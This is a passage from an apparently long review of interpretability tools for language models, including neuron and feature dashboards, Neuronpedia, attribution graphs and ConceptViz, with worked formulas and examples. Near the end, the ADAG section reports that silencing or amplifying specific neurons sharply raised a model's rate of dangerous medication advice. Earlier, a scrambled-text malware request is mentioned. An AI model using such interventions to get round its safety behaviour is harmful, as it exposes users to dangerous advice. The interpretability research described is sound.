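| −2 | 3 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 |

The first and last rows both have positive activations, but they come from very different hidden states. A list of the highest activations would consist almost entirely of cases like the first row.

GLUScope, which Gerstner and Schütze built for the open model OLMo 7B, shows the four cases separately. Each neuron's page starts with a table of how often each sign combination occurs and the range of its activations. The page then shows 16 example texts for each of four quantities in each combination, or 256 in all. The website includes only a few hand-picked neurons, since no one could look at every neuron in a model, but users can generate a page for another neuron from the stored activations in under a minute.

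Their main example is a neuron in the last layer whose output vector points in the direction of the word "again". On 67.7 percent of tokens, the gate was positive and the other number negative, so the neuron made "again" less likely. When both numbers were positive, the activation reached 3.48, but the texts had no obvious pattern. The texts had a clear pattern when both were negative, which happened on 17 percent of tokens. The next word was often "again" or could have been, as after "once". These activations never exceeded 1.58, so Neuroscope's method and Transluce's positive list would both have missed them.

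This is a good reason to separate the signs, although the evidence is from one neuron and was reported by the tool's own developers. For most of this neuron's sign combinations, the examples still did not explain much. Reading 256 texts per neuron also brings back the problem that automated explanations were meant to solve.

### Starting from a prompt

Most users want to understand a particular output, and only some of a model's neurons matter for it. *Exploring the neural landscape* (Woodman, Wen and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents NeuronautLLM, a tool that takes a user's prompt, finds the neurons that influence the model's response and displays them with their explanations. The paper includes case studies of model reasoning and social bias. Two experts reviewed the tool, and five specialists in language models took part in interviews and usability tests, with very positive results.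 Such tests can show that people find a tool easy to use, but not that the model relied on the neurons displayed.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested that second point on Llama 3.1 8B. Their task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They scored each neuron by

$$\Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

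where $\Delta v$ is how much the neuron's activation changes when the subject switches between singular and plural, and $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. The derivative estimates how strongly the neuron affects that preference. A neuron that changes by 4 but has a derivative of 0.1 scores 0.4, while one that changes by only 1 with a derivative of 2 scores 2. Ranking by activation would have put them in the opposite order.

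They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token, were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference. When they instead set only those neurons to their averages, the preference almost disappeared. Groups of neurons did about as well as groups of SAE features of the same size. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the coordinates of the feed-forward network's output, which required groups about 100 times as large.

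So a browser that starts from a prompt could reasonably show a few hundred of nearly half a million neurons. Learned features may also overlap with neurons more than researchers expected. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". A transcoder is a network trained to imitate a feed-forward network using a small number of active features.

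## Feature dashboards and Neuronpedia

Most tools that display sparse autoencoder (SAE) features use some version of the same page, called a feature dashboard. The design comes from Bricken and colleagues, who in 2023 published a page for every feature in 90 dictionaries, where a dictionary is the full set of features from one SAE. The features came from small one-layer language models. Users can search the pages or list them in different ways, for example by highest activation or in random order. A second interface shows every feature active on each token of a text, but only for 25 prepared texts.

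### One feature page, panel by panel

Feature A/1/3450 responds to text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. ("A" is the model, "1" is the dictionary with 4,096 features, and 3450 is the feature's number.) It makes a good test case because software can recognize Arabic script from the characters alone, so Bricken and colleagues could check whether the feature responds to what its page suggests.

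The largest panel shows short text excerpts, with each token colored by the feature's activation. Like OpenAI's Neuron viewer, it includes examples with weak activations as well as strong ones. The software divides the range from zero to the highest activation into equal intervals and samples examples from each.

Underlines in the same texts show how the feature affects the model's predictions. The software sets the feature to zero throughout the text, reruns the rest of the model and compares the probability of each token. Blue marks tokens that the feature made more likely, and red marks those it made less likely. Removing A/1/3450 made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters and better only at predicting punctuation that other scripts also use.

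The examples are less useful for finding text that the feature misses. In a random sample, A/1/3450 was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and another feature for Arabic script, A/1/3134, was active on exactly those five. A user would notice this in the interface that shows all the features active on one text, but probably not on either feature's own page.

A histogram shows how often the feature is active at each strength. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues also colored the bars by whether the token was Arabic. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25 percent for the weakest activations and 98 percent for those above 5. Most features respond to something that no simple rule can detect, such as text about fantasy games. Their histograms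 are not colored this way, so users have to judge the weak activations from a few examples.

The next panel lists the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. Leaving out some rescaling, the effects on the scores of all tokens are

$$w = d\,W_{\text{down}}\,W_U$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction, $W_{\text{down}}$ is the second matrix of the feed-forward network and $W_U$ is the output matrix. This is the logit lens applied to a feature instead of a hidden state. If a token has a weight of 0.5 and the feature's activation is 6, the feature adds 3 to the token's score. That multiplies the token's odds against a token with zero weight by $e^3 \approx 20$. At an activation of 1, the factor is only about 1.6. For A/1/3450, most tokens had weights near zero, while those for Arabic script formed a small separate group at the top.

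Much of such a list can be noise. Bricken and colleagues compared two features from models that differed only in their random starting points. Both features were active on "pone", a journal abbreviation used in citations, and their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their weights across the vocabulary were negatively correlated. The only token that both strongly promoted was the period that follows "pone" in a citation, so trying to interpret the rest of either list would waste a user's time. In a model with many layers, the list also leaves out what later layers do with the feature.

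Another panel lists the neurons and features whose activations correlate most with the feature's. The neuron most correlated with A/1/3450 responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone browsing neurons would not have found an Arabic detector. The most correlated feature in the second model (0.91) also responded to Arabic script, which suggests the feature is not an accident of one training run. However, a correlation list could easily omit A/1/3134, because that feature is active where A/1/3450 is not.

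Finally, the dashboard includes an explanation that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote from 49 examples across the whole activation range and the promoted and suppressed tokens. Bricken and colleagues scored the explanations by having Claude use them to predict activations on new examples, much as OpenAI had done for neurons. They also had Claude use the explanation to predict whether the feature would promote a given token. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

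The second test was useful on a model with randomly shuffled weights. When an SAE was trained on this model, the explanations of its features predicted activations better, at the median, than the explanations of the real features did. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to one token wherever it appeared, which is easy to describe. But on the promoted tokens, Claude did no better than chance. A good score for predicting activations is therefore not enough to show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

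Bricken and colleagues picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to check. For a fairer sample, one of them rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not guess what the neuron represented.

### SAE Visualizer, SAEDashboard and Neuronpedia

Other researchers soon wanted such pages for their own SAEs. McDougall (2024) released *SAE Visualizer*, an open-source library that produces them. In a second view, the user enters a prompt and sees the features that score highest on it by a chosen measure. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team commented on the *sae vis announcement post* that the library had saved them from writing their own. *SAEDashboard* adapts McDougall's code to produce pages in large numbers.

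Neuronpedia let people view the pages without running any code. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it to collect explanations of neurons from volunteers. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the site then turned to hosting SAE features and tools for studying them. An early collection came from Joseph Bloom, who had trained SAEs on GPT-2 small. Lin uploaded about the first 3,000 features from each of the model's 12 layers and added what he called the "Anthropic dashboard".

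By October 2026, Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. It listed 40 models, counting base and chat versions separately, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The list included no Claude models. Its collections include Alibaba's Qwen Scope and both versions of Gemma Scope.

A Neuronpedia dashboard shows the text examples that activate a feature most strongly, the tokens it promotes most and how often it is active. It also has a box for testing the feature on new text, which partly makes up for the weakness of the examples panel. Someone who suspects that an Arabic feature is inactive on the prefix "al-" can test a few words that contain it. Each page has its own link, so researchers can cite a feature or embed its dashboard in an article. Neuronpedia now also offers shareable pages for attention heads.

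Users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors in two ways. One matches the query to the written explanations by meaning, so it finds a feature only if its explanation is roughly right. The other runs the user's text through a model and lists the features that respond most strongly, without relying on explanations. Users can also steer a model by choosing a feature and a strength, then see how the output changes. Programmers can do all of this through an API that has been open since March 2024.

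### Dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million features

The first dashboards described models too weak to hold a conversation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the same approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer. Many features were dead, meaning that they were not active on any of 10 million tokens:

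| Features | Dead | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The paper prints a few of each feature's 20 strongest examples, and clicking on the feature's number opens a larger random sample in a browser. The examples come from public text datasets that contain none of the conversations used to train Claude as an assistant. Templeton and colleagues warn that these examples may therefore poorly represent features that matter mainly in chats.

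The best-known page belongs to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus rated how well this description fitted about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active. The texts that activated it most strongly fitted very well, while those with weaker activation included mentions of other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name gives "a false sense of security".

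Both observations can be true. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on ten tokens about the bridge and 0.5 on 90 tokens about other things. A name that refers to the bridge fits only 10 percent of the active tokens, but those tokens account for 69 percent of the total activation (100 of 145 units). Templeton and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they affect the model most. This is a fair reason to name a feature after its strongest activations, but weaker ones can matter too, as they did for some neurons in Transluce's interface.

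To test what a feature does, Templeton and colleagues steered the model. They fixed feature $i$ at a chosen value $c$ and left the SAE's reconstruction error in place, which amounts to

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $f_i(x)$ is the feature's normal activation and $d_i$ is its direction. With the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature for errors in code had equally clear effects. At a high value, Claude reported an error in correct code, and at a strongly negative value, it ignored a real one.

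Experiments that change a feature's value are much better evidence of its role than highlighted text. However, interesting results usually required values outside the range the feature reaches by itself, and the model produced nonsense at around 100 times the feature's own maximum. The experiments show what a direction can make the model do, which may differ from what the feature does at ordinary strength.

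### Neighborhood maps and feature splitting

The feature browser also has maps of the features around a chosen one. Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine similarity of the features' directions and used UMAP to arrange features from all three dictionaries on one plane. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a San Francisco park, were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Around a feature for immunology, one group of features concerned specific diseases and another concerned vaccines and laboratory techniques. Features for legal and social immunity formed a separate group near the edge.

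The maps also show that larger dictionaries divide a feature into more specific ones. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Bricken and colleagues had already named this feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, which had one feature in a dictionary of 512 and three in a dictionary of 4,096.

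One of the three features responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The digit feature reflected how the model splits text into tokens. Two digits in a row would form a single token, so after a token with one digit, the next token can't start with another. The third feature's examples looked like the others, but when the researchers decoded them, they found readable text, which the other two features' strongest examples did not contain. A dashboard would have shown these examples, but a user would have had to think of decoding them.

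Because features split, their number is partly a choice made by whoever trains the SAE. Several broad features can both split and merge to form narrower ones, so the features don't form a neat tree. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. They suggest using a small dictionary for an overview and a larger one for details, which would be a sensible way to organize a browser. On Neuronpedia, a user who opens a single feature may not know whether it is one of a hundred similar ones.

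Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. Features for earthquakes appeared near the San Francisco features in the two larger dictionaries but had no counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. In tests with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, whether a dictionary included a concept depended mainly on how often the concept appeared in the training text. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept that was slightly rarer than one token in $N$, where $N$ is the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

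A failed search therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a concept, because the model may represent it with several broader features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

### Which page to open

Reading 50 million dashboards at one minute each would take 95 years without a break. Neuronpedia and its predecessors have let users sort by highest activation or jump to a random feature, but these options barely narrow down which dashboards to read.

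Templeton and colleagues mostly found features by entering a prompt and looking at those most active on a particular token. This worked well for "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", where the bridge feature ranked first. But the top features often concerned punctuation, grammar or single words. In those cases, the researchers used several prompts on the same subject, kept only the features active on all of them, and removed any also active on unrelated prompts. With images, they used a picture of Taylor Swift as the unrelated prompt for a picture of the bridge. These methods require the user to know what to look for.

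Finding the features behind a particular answer is harder still. Given "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", Claude has to get from the player to Los Angeles, then California, then Sacramento. Templeton and colleagues switched off each active feature in turn and measured the effect on the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, ranked 70th by activation, and the one for California ranked 97th. The California feature's page is easy to understand, but a user reading pages in order of activation would reach it only after 96 others. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

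## Attribution graphs: showing the features that act on one prompt

Switching off features one at a time, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Kobe Bryant prompt, shows which features affect the answer but not how they affect each other. An attribution graph shows the features that contributed to a prediction, with an estimate of how much each one raised or lowered the others. Like the LM Transparency Tool's diagrams, it covers one prompt and one predicted token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presented Anthropic's method for making these graphs and an interactive interface for it.

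### A model with its feed-forward networks replaced

SAE features are awkward for this purpose. One feature's effect on a later one passes through feed-forward networks, whose nonlinear functions make it hard to say which feature caused what. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced these networks with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a single transcoder that imitates all of them. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated output of that layer and every later one. For layer $\ell$, the imitation is

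$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$.

Letting features act across layers makes the graphs shorter. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had Copenhagen features only at layer 1. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph doesn't show. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if this reinforcement happens in the model itself.

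Attention weights and normalization are also nonlinear, so the method records their values from the real model's run on the prompt and holds them fixed. It adds an error node wherever the imitation differs from the real output. The resulting model matches the real one exactly on that prompt, and the effects of features on each other are additive.

### Edges and pruning

The interface lays out the nodes by token from left to right and by layer from bottom to top. The prompt's tokens are at the bottom and the predicted token is at the top. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

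$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of it on the input of $t$.

Suppose a "say Austin" feature, which makes the model more likely to write "Austin", receives 3 from a Texas feature, 2 from a "say a capital" feature and $-1$ from an error node. Their sum, 4, is the feature's activation if it is above the threshold. The "say Austin" feature then adds 6 to the score for "Austin", and the Texas feature adds another 4 directly.

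To decide which nodes to keep, the software ignores the signs and converts each node's inputs into shares. "Say Austin" supplies 0.6 of the input to the final score, and Texas supplies 0.4. Texas also supplies 3 of the 6 units that reach "say Austin", so its total influence is $0.4 + 0.6 \cdot 0.5 = 0.7$. "Say a capital" has an influence of 0.2 and the error node 0.1. For a whole graph, with the shares in a matrix $P$, the sum over paths of every length is

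$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the software keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. It then keeps the edges responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues tried several thresholds on one prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
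|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph, counting pruned nodes as errors. The default graph here is small enough to read but misses 30 percent of that input. Other graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning.

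### Supernodes and the capital of Texas

Users do the last reduction by hand. They click on nodes to see their example texts and promoted tokens, label them, and combine those with similar roles into "supernodes". In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each for the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the first letter mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues combined the three into one supernode.

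Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a CLT with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". Grouping the features reduced the graph to a few boxes. "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both activate "say Austin". The model also seems to use a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

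They tested this by changing features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it continue with words that were not capitals. They also took California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated these instead, the model answered "Sacramento". (Zahedi and colleagues later made a similar swap in Gemma 3 4B using lens directions.)

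Changes in the model's answers are better evidence than changes in other features. The experiments hold activations before a chosen layer at the values set by the change, which guarantees some agreement with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

Researchers can mislabel features, as a study of addition showed. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A diagonal line means the feature responds to a particular sum, while a regular grid of points means it responds to particular last digits. Working from example texts alone, they had labeled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, but the plot showed that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Few subjects allow such a complete plot, so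 similar mistakes in other graphs would be much harder to notice.

### What the graphs leave unexplained

Without error nodes and fixed attention, the largest CLT for Anthropic's small 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the model itself on only 50 percent of test prompts. The error nodes close this gap, but no one can interpret them. In one example graph, only 61 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began at error nodes. In another case, the model refused a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

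Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attended to a particular token, only what information it moved from that token. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, in which option B was 1945. The graph linked the answer to features active on the tokens after "(B)", but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

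The graphs also normally omit inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Claude has features that represent being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan but not one about the invented "Michael Batkin", a user has to compare the two prompts.

The edges are only estimates of what happens in the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in that model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. The predictions were much less accurate many layers after the change. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

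Franco, Rohr and colleagues address the attention gap in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) with ACC++, a method that needs no replacement model. For each head, it finds a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would stop the head from attending to a given token. They traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B and found that a feed-forward network at layer 17 causes a head at layer 18 to attend to geographic associations, and that this head moves "Austin" from the token "Dallas" to the end of the prompt.

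The ACC++ account has no separate Texas step, possibly because the method does not trace what causes a feed-forward network's output, which attribution graphs show. The descriptions of the signals are also uncertain. In tests on a different task, only 31 percent of Gemma's signals had a description that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random text.

### circuit-tracer and CLT-Forge

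Outsiders cannot run these methods on Claude because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. The company instead released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for other models, which it credits to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two researchers in its fellows program. According to its PyPI page, the library computes a graph for any model with suitable transcoders, displays it in the original papers' interface, and lets users test the graph by setting features to new values. Users can also explore graphs on Neuronpedia, which hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

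The library requires trained transcoders, and training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) takes a lot of compute and storage. *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library by Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), is meant to make this training practical for academic groups. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Compression reduced the stored activations from roughly 20 terabytes to 4.

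CLT-Forge uses circuit-tracer to compute the graphs and adds its own interface, where users can group features, draw edges between the groups and intervene on a whole group. For GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, about 80 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt. That is more than in Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts differ, so the figures don't show that these CLTs are better. Draye and colleagues evaluated the library's speed and accuracy, but not whether people understand the graphs.

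### ELIA: a written summary beside the graph

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application for people without training in interpretability. One of its three pages shows a graph of features in OLMo 2 7B. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that accepts images, writes a summary from a picture of the graph and a list of the main features. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the summary describes features for articles and country-related terms in the early layers and features for geographical knowledge in the late layers.

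These labels are vague, perhaps because the CLT has only 512 features per layer, compared with 65,536 in the CLT-Forge example. Still, switching off the selected features changed the output's probability much more than switching off random ones.

ELIA also splits each summary into claims and checks them against the graph's data. It verified 45 of 46 claims in the graph overviews, but some of these checks were weak. Simple programs check the numbers, while the model that wrote the summary checks the more general claims. The model accepted one claim, that early layers encode the basic elements of the text, because it matched a "well-established general principle", but a general principle is not evidence about the features in this particular graph.

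Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices averaged 95 percent, intermediates 98 percent and experts 100 percent. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that ELIA's summaries helped novices catch up. However, no group answered the questions without the summaries, and the questions may have been easy, given the high scores. In interviews, some users found the main circuit graph overwhelming and preferred a view of one feature's local connections. Participants also often relied on the facilitator for context.

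### Grouping neurons by their effects

Fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours, and most of the work is deciding which nodes belong together. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for graphs of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron on each prompt, the system estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token.

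Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. With $p$ as the cosine similarity of their input lists and $q$ as that of their output lists, the score is

$$\frac{2\,p^+ q^+}{p^+ + q^+}$$

where $p^+$ and $q^+$ are the same values with negatives set to zero. If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the score is 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. If the neurons have opposite effects on the output, $q$ is negative and the score is 0. This matters because a supernode that mixes neurons for and against "Austin" would partly cancel itself out in an experiment. ADAG averages the scores over many prompts and divides the neurons into a number of groups that the user chooses.

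Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs, and a simulator scores the descriptions, as in OpenAI's work on neurons. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas prompt, the automated descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, about the same as an expert's 0.78. For outputs, the automated descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. The system could pick the best of 20 attempts, which gave it an advantage.

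When ADAG also grouped the neurons, it produced a group labeled "Dallas Texas". Setting those neurons to zero cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Silencing a group for the names of capitals made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 percent. Silencing most other groups individually had little effect.

Arora and colleagues also examined a prompt in which the user complains about the "ridiculous" advice they have received. Normally, 28 percent of the model's responses gave dangerous advice about leftover pills. Silencing 13 neurons labeled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88 percent, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons that responded to "ridiculous" raised it to 90 percent. Some of the altered responses were incoherent, but the neuron groups had helped the researchers find specific words in the prompt that affected the model's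 behavior.

### Letting a language model do the grouping

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler approach with Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches and cleans up the result. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

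They tested it on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. For 97 of them, the system produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Of the other three graphs, it missed the relevant features in two, and the third had no such features left after pruning. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it.

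Patel and colleagues also compared their automated groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the group's one member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 81 percent of the time for automated groups of similar size and 67 percent for the human ones. When it had to match the groups to example texts, both kinds scored 82 percent. The first test favors the automated system because that system forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions, whereas people also use the graph itself. For example, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" in their Michael Jordan group because of its role in that prompt.

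The automated system ignores each feature's layer, token and connections to other features. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps of the calculation.

Annotation is cheap enough that researchers can search for interesting graphs without choosing a question first. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages, which would cost about $50 at 5 cents each. GPT-5.4 then rated the graphs on criteria such as hidden intermediate steps and unexpected mechanisms. The ratings narrowed the set to ten graphs for people to review, and two of those were interesting.

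In one of the two graphs, the model continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features may only have helped predict "Fork". In the other graph, the model had to name an Academy Award category, and separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other films were active at once. The researchers reviewed only the ten selected graphs, so we can't tell how many interesting ones the filter rejected.

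## ConceptViz: finding features by searching for a concept

ConceptViz helps users find and test a feature that matches a concept they type in, such as "superhero". Li and colleagues presented it in November 2025 at IEEE VIS, a visualization conference. Neuronpedia can also search its explanations by meaning, but ConceptViz adds a ranking of the model's layers, a map of each layer's features and a check of the explanation against example texts. Li and colleagues call the three stages of this work identification, interpretation and validation.

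The examples in ConceptViz use Gemma 2 2B, with one SAE of 16,384 features for the residual stream at each of its 26 layers. The example texts and explanations come from Neuronpedia, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations.

### Choosing a layer

An embedding model from OpenAI turns the user's query and each of the roughly 426,000 explanations into a vector of 3,072 numbers. ConceptViz computes the cosine similarity between the query and every explanation, then charts the 2,000 highest similarities. GPT-4o suggests rewordings for ambiguous queries such as "interest", which could mean a hobby, attention or the charge on a loan.

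In ConceptViz's first example, a user searched for "plant" and accepted the suggestion "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture" because it was similar to more explanations. The new query may not be better, though, because it could score higher just for being phrased like a typical explanation, such as "references to plants and plant-related topics".

To recommend a layer, Li and colleagues take the 10, 100 and 1,000 features closest to the query. For each of these sets, they rank the layers by how many of the features belong to them. A layer's score is the average of its three ranks:

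$$\text{AvgRank}(i) = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{K \in \{10,\,100,\,1000\}} \text{Rank}(i, K)$$

Suppose two of the 26 layers have these numbers of matching features:

| | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 5** | 4 (1st) | 9 (2nd) | 45 (9th) | 4 |
| **Layer 20** | 2 (2nd) | 8 (3rd) | 60 (4th) | 3 |

Layer 20 ranks above layer 5, although layer 5 has twice as many of the ten closest features. The average favors layers that do fairly well in all three sets, which makes sense for a broad concept but less so for someone who needs one very close match. The top-10 rank is also unstable, because ten features can belong to at most ten layers. At least 16 layers therefore have none, and a single feature can move a layer up many places. ConceptViz also lists the three results separately, and users should check them before relying on the average.

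For "plant", the closest matches were mostly in the early layers, and the user chose layer 4. The ranking counts only explanations that resemble the query, and features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, so they are easy to describe with the word "plant". The ranking therefore doesn't show that the model represents plants mainly in its early layers.

### A map of explanations

Once the user has chosen a layer, ConceptViz uses UMAP to place the explanations of its features on a plane. A red pin marks the query, and blue points mark the features that match it. Features with similar explanations are close together, even if their directions in the model differ. The neighborhood maps by Templeton and colleagues used the directions instead, so a feature with a wrong explanation could still appear beside related ones. In ConceptViz, it would appear near features with explanations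 similar to the wrong one.

The software divides the map into regions by starting with every feature in its own group and repeatedly merging the two groups that, when combined, add the least to the variation within groups. Stopping at 90, 30 and 10 groups gives three levels of detail. As the user zooms in, each large group splits into smaller ones in similar colors.

Each group's label consists of the five words with the highest scores on

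$$\frac{\text{uses of the word in the group}}{\text{all words in the group}} \times \log\frac{\text{number of groups}}{\text{groups that contain the word}}$$

If "flowers" makes up 2 percent of the words in a group and occurs in two of ten groups, its score is $0.02 \cdot \ln 5 \approx 0.032$. If "text" makes up 5 percent but occurs in all ten groups, its score is $0.05 \cdot \ln 1 = 0$. The labels are therefore words that distinguish a group from the others. The software also removes some uninformative terms using handwritten rules.

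The user started in a scientific region, zoomed in to a group about food and then found one about the environment. That group contained feature 983, with the explanation "references to plants and plant-related topics". According to the ConceptViz user guide, a sidebar also lists the features in order of similarity to the query. The list is probably better for finding a single feature, because UMAP can distort neighborhoods (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*).

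### The factory in the plant feature

The page for feature 983 lists the tokens the feature promotes and the tokens on which it is most active, including "plant", "plants" and "planted". A matrix beside these lists compares the feature's explanation with its behavior, and is the most original part of ConceptViz.

Each cell is one example text. Its vertical position is the text's rank by the feature's highest activation on it, and its horizontal position is the text's rank by similarity to the explanation, measured with the same kind of embedding as the search. If the explanation is good, the texts should lie near the diagonal. A sentence about watering plants would rank high on both. A text in the upper left activates the feature strongly but has little to do with the explanation, so the explanation may be incomplete. A text in the lower right fits the explanation but hardly activates the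 feature, so the explanation may be too broad.

For feature 983, one text in the upper left of the matrix used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature evidently responded to the word itself and not only to vegetation. A user could also have found this text in a list of highlighted examples, but the matrix showed which text to read first.

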